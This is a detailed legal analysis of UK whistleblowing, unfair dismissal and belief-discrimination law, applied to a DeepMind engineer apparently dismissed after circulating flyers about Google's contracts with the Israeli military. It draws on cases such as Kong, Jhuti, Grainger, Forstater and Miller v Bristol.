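The tribunal gave its decision in February 2025. Hall, in *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO*, reports that Stewart won her claim that losing her security clearance was a detriment for making a protected disclosure, as well as her claim of ordinary unfair dismissal. She lost her claims over her suspension and automatically unfair dismissal.

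According to Stewart in *Protecting public interest whistleblowers*, the tribunal accepted the BBC as a recipient because it was reasonable to go to "the UK's public service broadcaster" when the allegations were already public and ministers were publicly disputing them.

The engineer can use much of this. The allegations about Project Nimbus were also already public, and Google was disputing them. The tribunal found a clear public interest in the evacuation because lives were potentially at stake, and he would argue the same about Gaza. Stewart also won despite declining to take part in the department's own "lessons learned" exercise, which she expected to be a whitewash, so distrust of internal channels does not necessarily defeat a claim.

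But Stewart had worked in the crisis centre and could confirm from experience what ministers were denying. The engineer would be in a similar position if he knew from his work which DeepMind models reached the Israeli military. If he had only read the same articles as his colleagues, he could not say that they needed to hear it from him. The BBC could also broadcast Stewart's account and question ministers about it, which a DeepMind researcher reading a flyer could not do.

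A partial defeat like hers would be more damaging for him. She had worked in government for seven years, so she could still claim ordinary unfair dismissal. If he had less than two years' service and lost on automatically unfair dismissal, he would normally be left with only the complaint about earlier detriments, even if the tribunal found that he had made protected disclosures.

The decision does not bind other tribunals. Protect, a whistleblowing charity that welcomed the ruling, called it "unusual and hugely significant". Because it is unusual, a claimant should probably be cautious about relying on it.

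The 2023 ruling may also affect how the engineer proves what he believed. The judge ordered Stewart to delete all or part of five paragraphs of her witness statement because they infringed parliamentary privilege, which prevents courts from questioning what people say in Parliament. If the engineer quotes a minister's statement to the Commons about Gaza to show that it was wrong, Google could object on the same ground.

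### The lifetime ban on criticism

Some DeepMind employees in Britain have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google publicly, even after they leave. The clause attracted attention in the autumn of 2026, when Liguori resigned and spoke to the BBC despite it. Colleagues then checked their own contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, which many had to sign to get the job. Google has not disclosed how many people are subject to it, and whether the engineer is one of them has not been reported.

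The clause concerns public criticism, so it probably did not cover flyers inside the office. It is more relevant to what he and his former colleagues can say now.

Section 43J stops confidentiality clauses from blocking protected disclosures, and it applies equally to clauses that ban criticism. It applies even if the clause doesn't mention whistleblowing, and it covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts. Former employees can benefit too, because the EAT held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that a worker can make a protected disclosure after the job has ended.

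Section 43J voids the clause only so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. A former employee might tell a journalist that a named Google model was selecting targets in residential areas, and that her managers ignored her when she told them. If she reasonably believes this is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and acts reasonably in going to the press, section 43G protects the disclosure and the clause cannot stop her. Another former employee might tell the same journalist that Google has betrayed its principles and that its leaders are cowards. He has disclosed none of the wrongs on the statutory list, so section 43J does not release him from his promise not to criticise the company.

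A researcher who wants to warn the public about AI has a good chance of qualifying under the health and safety heading if they have test results showing that a released product gives dangerous medical advice. A researcher who fears that a model three years from now might escape human control would find it harder to show that the danger was likely.

#### Google's promise not to enforce it

International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google promised UK staff in November 2026 not to enforce the clause against former employees, and that it dropped the restriction on them from new contracts but not existing ones.

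For former staff, the promise covers more than section 43J, because it extends to criticism that reveals no wrongdoing. The man who called Google's leaders cowards could rely on it, though it is less secure than a change to his contract. If he spoke out because of the promise, a court might well hold Google to it under promissory estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a promise when that would be unfair. But Google could perhaps withdraw the promise for future remarks by giving reasonable notice, which is why staff have asked the company to amend the old contracts.

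As reported, the promise does not help people who still work at Google. It also does not release anyone from confidentiality duties, which are separate from a ban on criticism. A former employee who published the terms of a customer's contract could still face a claim for breach of confidence unless the publication was a protected disclosure.

One DeepMind employee, quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, argued that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Whatever Google intended, an unenforceable clause can intimidate someone who has not taken legal advice. Section 43J does not require employers to delete such a clause or warn staff about its limits.

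The clause should not prevent former colleagues from giving evidence for the engineer. The tribunal can order a witness to attend, and Google cannot sue a witness over the evidence they give. If he settles, Google may ask him for a new promise not to criticise the company. Section 43J would limit that promise in the same way, though it would not stop him from giving up his claim for money.

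## Was he dismissed for what he disclosed, or for how he acted?

If the tribunal finds that at least one of the engineer's messages was a protected disclosure, it must decide why Google acted against him. The law requires a closer link between a disclosure and a dismissal than between a disclosure and earlier treatment, so he could win his complaint about the meetings and lose the one about his dismissal on the same evidence.

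### The two tests

Under section 103A of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the sole or principal reason for it was a protected disclosure. The Court of Appeal explained in *Abernethy* (1974) that the reason for a dismissal is the facts the employer knew, or the beliefs it held, that led it to dismiss. If managers had two reasons, the tribunal must decide which was the main one. An employee whose disclosure was the lesser reason loses under section 103A, even if he would have kept his job had he not made the disclosure.

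In *El-Megrisi* (2009) the EAT held that a tribunal should ask whether an employee's protected disclosures, taken together, were the main reason for the dismissal. The engineer does not have to show which forum post or email led to his dismissal, but he cannot count messages that were not protected disclosures.

Section 47B, which covers detriment, has a lower threshold. The disclosure need only have "materially influenced" the employer, meaning that it had more than a trivial influence. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal took this test from *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011) and described it as well established.

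Ms Fecitt and two other nurses at a walk-in centre reported that a colleague was exaggerating his qualifications. They were right, and he apologised, but other staff became hostile to them and the centre was bitterly divided. Managers moved two of the nurses elsewhere and stopped offering shifts to the third. The nurses lost their claim because the employment tribunal accepted that the managers were trying to repair a dysfunctional workplace and were not influenced by the disclosures themselves.

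The engineer's complaint would be about his meetings with human resources. A meeting can be a detriment if a reasonable employee would think it had put him at a disadvantage, but an unjustified sense of grievance doesn't count. His "strong impression" that Google discouraged criticism might therefore be enough if what the managers said would have given a reasonable person the same impression.

### Can he use the easier test for the dismissal?

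Until December 2026 the engineer could have tried to bring a detriment claim over his dismissal. Section 47B(2) excludes employees' dismissals from detriment claims, but lawyers had avoided this exclusion by suing colleagues over the dismissal. Since 2013 section 47B has made colleagues personally liable for mistreating a whistleblower, and the employer is usually liable for what they do. Alexander Osipov, the chief executive of an oil company, sued two directors over their part in his dismissal. The company was insolvent, so a claim against it alone was worth little. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that section 47B(2) did not protect the directors, who had to pay him well over £1 million.

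Employees then argued that if a manager was liable for the decision to dismiss, the employer must be liable for it too. Bird & Bird's *Frontline UK Employment Law Update Edition 41 2025* (2025) explains that this gave them the benefit of the "material influence" test. Ian Rice and Gail Treadwell both relied on the argument in separate claims against their employers.

The Court of Appeal ruled for the claimants in November 2025, although it disagreed with their reading of the law. Ion (2025), in *Whistleblowing dismissal as a detriment*, notes that Lady Justice Laing read section 47B(2) as barring claims that dismissal is a detriment, but was bound by *Osipov*. Irwin Mitchell's *Can an employee allege their dismissal is a detriment for whistleblowing?* adds that the court thought dismissal was by definition an act of the employer, so a colleague's part in it could not create a separate claim.

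The employers took the case to the Supreme Court. Their written argument, Wicked Vision and Barton Turns' *Appellants' Case* (2026), described the question as whether the Act gave a dismissed whistleblower one way to challenge the dismissal or two. On 2 December 2026 the court decided that there was only one and overturned *Osipov*. An employee can now challenge a dismissal only by suing the employer under Part X of the Act, which contains section 103A, according to Crane's *Richard Leiper KC acts for successful appellant in Wicked Vision v Rice* (2026). The justices recognised that the Part X test was harder to meet, but said this was because Parliament had created two separate regimes.

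The ruling applies to the engineer even though his job ended a year earlier, because courts treat such a ruling as stating what the Act always meant. He can no longer win the dismissal claim by showing that his disclosures were a real but secondary influence. He can still use the easier test for his complaint about the meetings, which he could in principle bring against individual managers as well as Google. Oddly, a contractor who counts as a "worker" but not as an employee could still use the easier test if Google ended the contract, because section 47B(2) excludes only employees.

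### Who has to prove the reason?

The leading case is *Kuzel v Roche Products* (2008). Dr Kuzel, who worked on regulatory affairs for the drug company Roche, claimed it had dismissed her for raising concerns about compliance. Roche said the reason was a breakdown in working relationships. The employment tribunal accepted neither explanation and found that her manager had lost his temper and ignored advice from human resources.

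Lord Justice Mummery rejected Dr Kuzel's argument that her explanation for the dismissal had to succeed once Roche's had failed. An employer has to prove its reason for dismissing someone. An employee who claims there was a different reason has to produce some evidence of it but does not have to prove it. If the tribunal rejects the employer's reason, it may infer that the employee is right, or it may conclude from the evidence that the true reason was one neither side had suggested.

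This applies to employees with enough service to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. An employee with less than two years' service has to prove that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, because otherwise the tribunal generally has no power to hear the unfair dismissal claim. The engineer's unknown start date could therefore decide who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

In a detriment claim, section 48 requires the employer to show the ground on which it acted. Tribunals normally expect some evidence from the worker first, and an employer does not automatically lose if it explains itself badly.

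If the tribunal rejects Google's case that the engineer resigned, Google will need evidence of why it dismissed him from managers who may have just testified that they did not dismiss anyone. A judge who disbelieves them could infer that Google was retaliating for the engineer's disclosures. But *Kuzel* also allows a more ordinary finding, such as that somebody in human resources badly mishandled a heated meeting.

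### Hidden motives

A tribunal usually looks at the reasons of the manager who decided to dismiss the employee. In 2019, the Supreme Court created an exception in *Royal Mail v Jhuti*. Kamaljeet Jhuti, who was on probation in a sales unit, told her line manager that she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on customer discounts. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation and then falsely portrayed her as a poor performer. Another manager believed this and dismissed her in good faith.

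The court held that Royal Mail had dismissed her for whistleblowing. If someone above an employee in the hierarchy decides that she should be dismissed because of her disclosure, and hides this behind an invented reason that the decision-maker accepts, the hidden reason is the legal reason for the dismissal.

Suppose a DeepMind director wanted the engineer out because of a detailed post about Project Nimbus, but told human resources only that he kept breaking a rule on leaflets. *Jhuti* might help him even if the person who dismissed him had never heard of the post. But unlike Ms Jhuti, whose poor performance was fabricated, he really did distribute leaflets, so he would have to persuade the tribunal that the director was using them as a pretext.

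The exception seems not to extend to detriment claims. Reed Smith's *Case law updates* describes an appeal in which the EAT overturned a finding that a dismissing manager was personally liable for whistleblowing detriment. The manager had not known about the disclosures, though a colleague who did know had allegedly manipulated the process. The EAT thought it wrong to hold an "innocent" individual liable, and without that liability the employer could not be liable on the manager's behalf. If the staff who held the engineer's meetings knew nothing of his protected messages, he would probably have to base a detriment claim on what the director personally did.

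### Separating the message from the conduct

Google's most likely defence is that it objected to the engineer's behaviour and not to anything he disclosed. Lawyers call this separability, and the courts developed it in three main cases.

*Martin v Devonshires Solicitors* (2010) concerned discrimination law, which protects people who complain of discrimination much as whistleblowing law protects people who disclose wrongdoing. Ms Martin, a secretary at a law firm, made serious allegations against partners there. The allegations were false, but she was mentally ill and believed them. The firm dismissed her because she could not accept that they were untrue and seemed likely to make more. The EAT held that the firm had not dismissed her for complaining, because its reasons were connected with her complaints but genuinely separate from them.

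Mr Justice Underhill gave simpler examples. An employer may discipline someone who threatens violence while making a genuine complaint, or who insists on making it by phoning the managing director at three in the morning. No sensible person would say the employer was punishing the complaint itself rather than the way the employee made it.

Mr Panayiotou, a police officer in Hampshire, reported failings in how his force dealt with victims of crime and with racism. An investigation largely supported him, but he was not satisfied with the response and campaigned for years, taking up a great deal of senior officers' time. He was also off sick for long periods. The force eventually dismissed him, formally because it considered his outside business incompatible with his job. In *Panayiotou v Kernaghan* (2014) the EAT upheld a finding that the force had acted because of his absence and the way he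 pursued his complaints, not because he had made disclosures. It also rejected the idea that separability applies only in exceptional cases.

In *Kong*, the disclosures and the conduct were much more closely connected. McFarlane recounts that Ms Kong, head of financial audit at a bank, made several protected disclosures about an investment product, and the head of legal, Ms Harding, challenged her view. The two exchanged emails after a difficult conversation. Ms Harding felt that Ms Kong had attacked her integrity, and told the head of human resources that she could no longer work with her. Senior executives then dismissed Ms Kong.

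The employment tribunal found that those who dismissed Ms Kong did so because of how she had treated Ms Harding, in particular by questioning Ms Harding's professional competence, and not because of her concerns about the product. The Court of Appeal upheld this finding. It also refused to use *Jhuti* to attribute Ms Harding's motives to the bank, since Ms Harding was not senior to Ms Kong and had not invented a reason for the others to adopt.

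Ms Kong won her ordinary unfair dismissal claim, although her whistleblowing claim failed. ICLR's *Kong v Gulf International Bank (UK) Ltd* (2022) records that one issue on appeal was whether those results were inconsistent. They were not, because an employer can dismiss someone for a lawful kind of reason and still treat them unfairly. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr Alan Smith v InvestCloud Limited* (2025) ended the same way, as did Josie Stewart's claim over her dismissal by the Foreign Office.

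Whistleblowers sometimes win on both tests. In *Ms J Cameron v Hutchison Technologies Limited*, the Employment Tribunal upheld the claimant's complaints of automatically unfair dismissal and detriment.

### Limits on the defence

Separability is open to abuse, since an employer that resents a disclosure can nearly always find something to dislike about how the employee made it. Mr Justice Underhill recognised this in *Martin*. People who complain often use intemperate language or get some facts wrong. He thought tribunals should treat an employer's objection to "ordinary" unreasonable behaviour of this kind as an objection to the complaint itself, and accept the distinction only in clear cases.

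Courts have limited similar defences in two other cases. In *Bass Taverns v Burgess* (1995), a pub manager who was also a union representative criticised his employer while recruiting new managers to the union. The Court of Appeal held that the company had acted against him for his union activities, even though some of his remarks went too far. In *Sinclair v Trackwork* (2020), a railway company asked an employee to introduce a safety procedure, then dismissed him because his efforts had upset his colleagues. The EAT held that the upset could not be separated from the safety work. Otherwise, an employer could remove a safety officer for the unpopularity that often comes from doing the job properly.

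A similar argument against the bank in *Kong* was that disclosures invariably upset people, so dismissing someone for the upset comes close to dismissing them for the disclosure. Littleton Chambers' *Kong in the Court of Appeal* describes how the charity Protect, which intervened in the case, relied on such decisions to argue for narrower limits on separability but did not ask the court to abolish it.

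The Court of Appeal declined to set a minimum level of misconduct. Lady Justice Simler said that separability is a label for one step in finding the real reason, not a rule of law. The tribunal identifies what motivated the decision-maker, then asks whether that can sensibly be separated from the disclosure. If the whistleblower's conduct was blameless, or no worse than ordinarily unreasonable, it is less likely to have been the real reason, and the tribunal should examine the employer's explanation particularly closely.

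Protect's *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022) calls the decision "worrying". The charity objects that an employer may now dismiss someone who raised serious concerns reasonably, if the employer itself found the behaviour objectionable. This describes the legal risk fairly, because section 103A depends on why the employer acted, not on whether it was right to. In practice, the more trivial the behaviour, the harder it is to believe that a large company dismissed someone for it.

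*Fecitt* also gives whistleblowers some help. Lord Justice Elias said that when an employer mistreats a whistleblower who has done nothing wrong, tribunals should look critically, even sceptically, at the employer's innocent explanation. The engineer will want the tribunal to see him as blameless, while Google will point to the flyers.

### Leaflets or Gaza?

In one version of events, Google had a rule against leaving unauthorised flyers around its offices, whatever their subject. Human resources explained the rule to him and told him he could keep raising his concerns by email or on the forum. He printed more flyers anyway, and Google dismissed him for disobeying. On those facts he would probably lose under section 103A even if the flyers were protected disclosures, because the rule applied regardless of what they disclosed.

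In the other version, managers did not mind people leaving leaflets about football and choir practice in the kitchen. They called him in because he was telling colleagues that Google supplied the Israeli military, told him to stop saying it in any form, and dismissed him when he did not. Google could call this disobedience too, but the only instruction he disobeyed was to keep quiet. If his messages were protected disclosures, an employer should not be able to turn them into misconduct by banning them first. Section 43J prevents a contract from banning protected disclosures, and it would be strange if a manager's instruction could ban them.

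The truth may well be somewhere in between. Google might have had a genuine policy on leaflets but rarely enforced it until a leaflet included the word "genocide". It might also have objected to the word itself, as it apparently did when it removed Liguori's posts. Google would say it objected to the tone, but "genocide" was also the substance of the engineer's allegation, and a softer word such as "harm" would have been a much less serious accusation against the armed forces. In *Martin*'s terms, using the word is closer to intemperate language than to a threat of violence, so an argument based on tone alone looks weak.

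The table shows how the two tests would apply to several possible findings. It assumes that at least one of his posts or emails was a protected disclosure, that the meetings were a detriment, and that Google had the same reasons for the meetings as for the dismissal.

| What the tribunal finds | Automatically unfair dismissal | Detriment at the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Google objected to unauthorised leaflets on any subject | Fails | Fails |
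| Google objected mainly to the leaflets, but his protected messages had more than a trivial influence | Fails | Succeeds |
| Google objected mainly to his protected messages and used the leaflets as an excuse | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Google objected only to what the flyers said, and the flyers were not protected disclosures | Fails | Fails |
| A director wanted him out over a protected post and gave human resources a false reason | Succeeds if the facts fit *Jhuti* | Probably fails against staff who did not know about the post |

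Since the Supreme Court's decision in December 2026, an employee in the situation described in the second row can no longer use the easier test by arguing that the manager's decision to dismiss was itself a detriment.

In the fourth row, Google would have acted against him purely for what he said, yet only his belief claim would survive. A similar distinction between what he said and how he acted applies to that claim.

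### What evidence would settle it?

The tribunal will decide mostly on documents written before anyone expected a hearing. These seem the most important:

- **Notes of the meetings.** Managers who were worried about leaflets would have talked about where he left them and whether he had permission. Notes that recorded a ban as wide as the one he says he understood, on *any* communication linking Google UK to the war, would badly damage a defence based on a leaflet policy.
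- **The policy and its history.** A rule that Google wrote years ago and enforced against everyone is good evidence for the company. A rule that appeared in September 2025 is not.
- **Other leafleters.** The best comparison is a colleague who ignored a warning about leaflets on some harmless subject. If Google only reminded that person of the rule again, it will have to explain why it treated the engineer differently.
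- **Colleagues who said the same things without leaflets.** No report suggests that Google dismissed anyone for signing the petition, and Liguori kept her job for more than a year after she began posting about Nimbus. Both facts help Google, though a signature is much less than a detailed allegation.
- **Messages between managers.** These could show who made the decision, what they had read, and whether they had talked about getting rid of him before the later flyers gave them a reason.
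- **Timing.** If Google ignored the first flyers and called him in the day after a detailed post about the Israeli contract, a judge may well infer that the post was what troubled it.

Some of this evidence may favour the engineer and some may favour Google. Because managers rarely write that they are dismissing someone for whistleblowing, a pattern will count for more than any single email.

Google would have to hand over relevant documents even if they harmed its case, and the engineer can separately request the personal data it holds about him. A tribunal can also draw its own conclusions from missing records. The Employment Tribunal's *Dr Susan Gilby v Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), in which a former hospital chief executive won her whistleblowing detriment claims, refers to a finding that her work emails had been deleted.

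Neither side can count on an appeal to correct findings about motive, because why a manager acted is a question of fact, not of law. In *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025), the claimant failed to persuade the Employment Appeal Tribunal to overturn a tribunal's conclusion that two detriments had nothing to do with his disclosures.

### The last whistleblower to sue Google in London

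Google recently won a case that depended on this kind of evidence. The claimant, Victoria Woodall, had held a senior sales post at the company since 2014. The Employment Tribunal published *Ms V Woodall v Google UK Ltd* (2026) on 10 March. The fullest account is *Woodall v Google* (2026) by VinciWorks, a company that sells compliance training.

In August 2022 a female client told Woodall that a Google manager had made explicit sexual comments at a business lunch, in front of his line manager, who did nothing. Woodall reported this to her managing director. Google investigated, found that the manager had behaved inappropriately towards other women, and dismissed him for gross misconduct.

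Woodall said her own line manager then retaliated. She complained that Google had given one of her successful client accounts to someone else, demoted her on an internal project, criticised her performance and lowered her rating. Google later made her redundant in a restructuring that removed about 26 people from her division, including her manager. She claimed whistleblowing detriment, victimisation under the Equality Act and disability discrimination, and the tribunal dismissed all three claims.

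Reports differ on whether she made a protected disclosure. Stephens (2026), in *Google beats retaliation complaint from redundant UK worker*, writes that she failed to establish that her complaints were whistleblowing. HR Grapevine, VinciWorks and HR Katha's *Google wins tribunal case as whistleblower retaliation claim is dismissed* (2026) report that her complaint did qualify, and VinciWorks adds that Google accepted this. The most likely explanation is that she made more than one complaint. According to VinciWorks, the tribunal accepted her report about the lunch but found little evidence that she also complained of a wider "boys' club" culture in that first report.

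Woodall lost because she could not connect her report with what happened to her. Google produced documents showing that it had planned some of the decisions before she made the report. The redundancies also affected too many people, at too many levels, to look like a way of removing one whistleblower. WhistleblowersUK's *Google UK whistleblower case exposes systemic failures in worker protections* (2026) is much harsher on the company, and says that her reward for protecting colleagues was to be given the name "Project Red". The tribunal was not persuaded that managers had targeted her for her report, although the name could suggest that they saw her as a problem.

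Her case is a warning for the engineer because she lost her detriment claim even though the test for it is the easier one. It also shows how well Google can document its decisions when it has to. But nobody has reported a restructuring in his part of DeepMind, and if Google's case is that he resigned, it cannot easily say it had planned his departure before he began to protest.

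## Is opposition to complicity in war crimes a protected belief?

The engineer's remaining claim, for belief discrimination, requires a belief that the Equality Act protects. Foxglove describes his as the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, which should qualify easily. But his flyers were about Google and an army, not war crimes in general, so the belief he most obviously expressed is harder to protect.

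### Section 10 and the five tests

Section 10 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers "any religious or philosophical belief", as well as the lack of one, but does not define "philosophical". The Act's official notes call the definition of belief broad, in line with the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 9 guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

Ministers did not originally expect the law to cover politics. *Anti-Zionism as 'Protected Belief'* (Bolton, 2025) recounts that the first regulations, in 2003, protected religious beliefs and "similar" philosophical ones. The Labour government said that supporting a political party would not count, any more than supporting a football team would. Parliament removed the word "similar" in 2006. The minister responsible thought the change made no difference, but left it to the courts to decide what a belief was.

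The EAT gave its answer in November 2009, in *Grainger v Nicholson*. Tim Nicholson had been head of sustainability at Grainger, a property company, until it made him redundant. Brightmine's *Grainger plc and others v Nicholson EAT/0219/09* summarises the belief he relied on: humanity is heading for catastrophic climate change, and we have a moral duty to act against it. He said that this affected where he lived, how he travelled, and what he bought and ate, according to Hempstead (2009), in *T W Nicholson v Grainger Plc and others*. Mr Justice Burton held that such a belief could qualify if Mr Nicholson genuinely held it, and set five tests that tribunals still use:

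1. The claimant genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information available at present.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

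Burton took much of this wording from a 1982 case in which the European Court of Human Rights sided with parents who objected to corporal punishment at their children's school. Later judges have stressed that the requirements are modest, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained in *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026). A tribunal must not decide whether the belief is correct.

To be protected, a belief must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, a requirement that has excluded very little since *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021). Maya Forstater believed that sex is biological and cannot change, and an employment tribunal held that her belief failed this test. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. Mr Justice Choudhury held that a belief fails only if it is comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, or promotes violence and hatred of the gravest kind, so a belief that shocks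 or offends people can still qualify.

Opposition to complicity in war crimes clearly passes this test, because war crimes are not a trivial subject. The tribunal would judge whether the engineer's belief is genuine mostly from his own evidence and conduct. Google could ask why someone with this belief worked for a company whose Israeli contract had been public since 2021. He might answer that Google did not drop its weapons pledge until February 2025, and that he then campaigned to restore it. People do not always live up to their beliefs, and a tribunal is unlikely to think him insincere because he tried to change his employer before leaving it.

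### Does it matter that almost everyone agrees?

Opposition to complicity in war crimes can qualify even though almost everyone shares it and Google's executives would presumably say that they do too. Neither section 10 nor *Grainger* requires a belief to be unusual. Christianity, for example, is protected even though many people hold it.

When the tribunal considers why Google acted, the company could still argue that its managers were unlikely to punish the engineer for a belief they share. This may be persuasive, but it is not a complete defence, because under section 24 of the Act it makes no difference whether the person accused of discrimination has the same protected characteristic.

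Direct discrimination also poses a problem of comparison, because the tribunal must compare the claimant with someone who lacks the protected characteristic but is otherwise in much the same position. If the belief is simply that complicity in war crimes is wrong, that person must have left similar flyers around the office without thinking such complicity wrong, and it is hard to imagine who would do that.

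The engineer can avoid some of this by explaining what is distinctive about his view. Many people condemn war crimes without thinking that software engineers share responsibility for what customers do with their software. He apparently thinks that engineers do share it and should act accordingly. Google's managers may well disagree, so the tribunal would have a real difference of belief to consider.

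### A belief, or an opinion about the news?

Google has more room to argue that his views on Gaza were only opinions. It would rely on *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), which Bolton describes. Mr McClintock was a magistrate who objected to placing children for adoption with same-sex couples. He said there was not enough research into the effects on children and accepted that further research might resolve his doubts. The EAT held that this was an opinion, but that his objection might have been protected if he had based it on religious or philosophical principle.

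The belief Foxglove describes passes this test easily, because no new report from Gaza could show that people *should* be complicit in war crimes. The main claim on the flyers seems closer to Mr McClintock's position, because the engineer would presumably withdraw it if he learned that Google had never supplied the forces he had in mind.

The engineer's whistleblowing and belief claims are in tension. To show that he reasonably believed Google was breaking the law, he wants to convince the tribunal that he weighed the evidence carefully and would have listened to an answer, but he also needs to show a settled conviction to establish that he held a philosophical belief. He can do both consistently by separating the principle, which he would not give up, from his conclusion that Google was violating it, which depended on what he had read.

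*Grainger* allows a claimant to combine a factual view with a moral principle. Mr Nicholson's belief joined a scientific prediction to a moral duty, and Burton rejected the company's argument that a view drawn from science could not be a belief. Thompsons' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson* quotes the employment judge who first heard the case, who found that Mr Nicholson had "settled views" and lived by them. The judge gave a view on whether air travel is environmentally desirable as an example of mere opinion. The principle that people must not help armies commit war crimes resembles the duty to act on climate change, while the claim that a particular cloud contract helps an army commit them is closer to a view on air travel.

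#### The Lloyds Bank case

In February 2026, two Lloyds Bank employees lost a case with facts quite like the engineer's because of this distinction. In May 2021, Afra Sohail and Aunngbeen Khalid had posted messages on internal channels urging the bank to divest from companies they said were profiting from breaches of international law in Palestine. The bank gave them final written warnings for gross misconduct and reported them to the Financial Conduct Authority. They claimed that the bank had discriminated against them because of their anti-Zionist beliefs and their Islamic beliefs about opposing oppression and racism.

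The fullest account is *Employment Tribunal Rules Against Claim of Discrimination against Two Muslim Employees* (2026) by ELSC, the legal group that instructed the women's barrister. ELSC reports that the tribunal thought the women's anti-Zionist views were still political opinions in May 2021. Sohail's had developed into a philosophical belief by the final hearing, more than two years later, but that was too late because a claimant must hold the belief when the employer acts. According to ELSC, the tribunal would have found discrimination if the women had held protected beliefs when the employer acted.

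The employment tribunal described *Ms A Sohail and Ms A Khalid v Lloyds Bank Plc* as "a difficult case to decide". The judges ruled for the bank and thought it was right to remove the posts, but they also thought its disciplinary action went "too far" (Claims Journal, 2026).

It is unclear what turns a political opinion into a philosophical belief, and another tribunal might have chosen an earlier date. The ruling shows that the engineer needs evidence of his belief from before autumn 2025, such as emails, campaigning, or work he refused on principle. If the first record of the belief is a statement he wrote with his solicitor in 2026, Google will say he developed it for the case.

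### How clear is "complicit"?

A belief must also be coherent to qualify. In a 2005 case about corporal punishment, Lord Nicholls said this means "intelligible and capable of being understood", and warned courts not to demand too much.

Most people understand the word "complicit" but disagree about whom it covers. Google might ask the engineer whether it covers a cook at DeepMind, a researcher who improves a general language model that a customer later uses to choose targets, or anyone who pays taxes to a government that exports weapons. If he cannot say, Google could argue that the belief gives no guidance.

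This argument would probably fail. Nearly every moral belief has hard cases, and Mr Nicholson's belief in a duty to act on climate change did not specify how many flights a year were acceptable. In *Forstater*, Choudhury thought it enough to define the parts of a belief that matter to the claim. The engineer therefore needs to explain what complicity means for someone who builds AI, but not whether a cook or a taxpayer is also complicit.

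The engineer could define complicity using the criminal law's definition of an accomplice. That definition is precise, but it requires knowledge, so it might not cover colleagues who had no idea how customers used their work, who were among the people he was trying to reach. Defining complicity as knowingly contributing work after being told what it is for would fit his conduct better.

In *Gray v Mulberry*, the claimed belief did not qualify for protection. Ms Gray refused to sign an agreement giving her employer, the fashion company Mulberry, rights over work she created. She relied on a belief in her right to own the copyright in her creative work. The employment tribunal found that the belief was not cogent enough, and the EAT upheld its decision. The Court of Appeal dismissed her further appeal in 2019, concluding that she refused to sign because the wording did not protect her interests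 well enough, not because of the belief.

The EAT's judgment in that case also helps the engineer, because Choudhury held that a belief need not influence all or even many parts of a person's life, as long as it affects one important part. The engineer therefore does not have to show that his opposition to war crimes affects his life outside work. He also had no private interest like Ms Gray's, since he did not stand to gain financially from winning his argument with Google.

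### The professor who won

The most important recent authority is David Miller's case against the University of Bristol, because it concerned a belief about Israel and has been to the EAT. The Employment Tribunals' *Dr David Miller v University of Bristol* (2024) records that Miller defined political Zionism as the ideology that a Jewish state ought to exist in the territory that was once the British Mandate of Palestine. He believed that this ideology was inherently racist, imperialist and colonial, and that people ought therefore to oppose it.

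He had plenty of evidence that his belief was more than an opinion. He had been an academic for over 20 years, and told the tribunal that he had formed his views on Zionism by the late 1990s, influenced by his doctoral research on Northern Ireland. His teaching and writing reflected those views. He said that his research on Zionism came after the belief and reinforced it. The university's barrister asked him about scholars who disagreed with him, and he had read their work.

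The university argued that his views were the product of research, that they were incoherent, and that he was at best indifferent to violence against Zionism. The tribunal rejected all three arguments. It accepted that he did not support violence and that his opposition to Zionism was not hostility to Jews. The university had already confirmed that it was not accusing him of antisemitism. The tribunal found his account of Zionism "at least coherent and cogent", but stressed that it did not endorse that account.

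The university dismissed Miller for a speech, a comment to a newspaper and an email to a student journalist, all in February 2021. In them he called Zionism racist, said that it must end, and attacked Jewish student societies as part of an Israeli lobbying campaign. The dean who dismissed him accepted in evidence that similar remarks about students in a pro-Zionist context would not have been gross misconduct. The tribunal concluded that his belief had materially influenced her decision and that a warning would have been enough. Miller won his claims of direct discrimination, unfair dismissal and dismissal without notice.

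The tribunal halved his basic and compensatory awards for unfair dismissal because his remarks about students were blameworthy and had contributed to his dismissal. It also found a 30% chance that the university would have fairly dismissed him by October 2023 over posts that August in which he claimed that Jews faced no discrimination and were overrepresented in positions of power.

The claimant and the University of Bristol both appealed. On 4 August 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the findings of discrimination and unfair dismissal, and the 50% reduction. It set aside the 30% figure because the employment tribunal had not explained it properly, and sent that question back. The employment tribunal has yet to decide the compensation for discrimination.

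Unlike the Bristol tribunal's judgment, the EAT's ruling binds a London tribunal. Google can therefore no longer argue that a belief falls outside section 10 just because it is political or concerns a single cause. Google can still argue that the engineer's evidence is weaker than Miller's. A professor who has published on a subject for decades can prove a settled belief much more easily than an engineer whose known writing consists of emails, forum posts and flyers.

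### Should the law protect political beliefs?

Some tribunals remain reluctant to treat political views as protected beliefs. Supporting a policy is not enough without some wider principle behind it. In *Fairbanks v Change Grow Live*, a former UKIP councillor said that colleagues had bullied her for supporting Brexit. The employment tribunal held that her support for Brexit was not a philosophical belief, according to the legal commentary *NO DEAL FOR BREXIT BELIEFS*.

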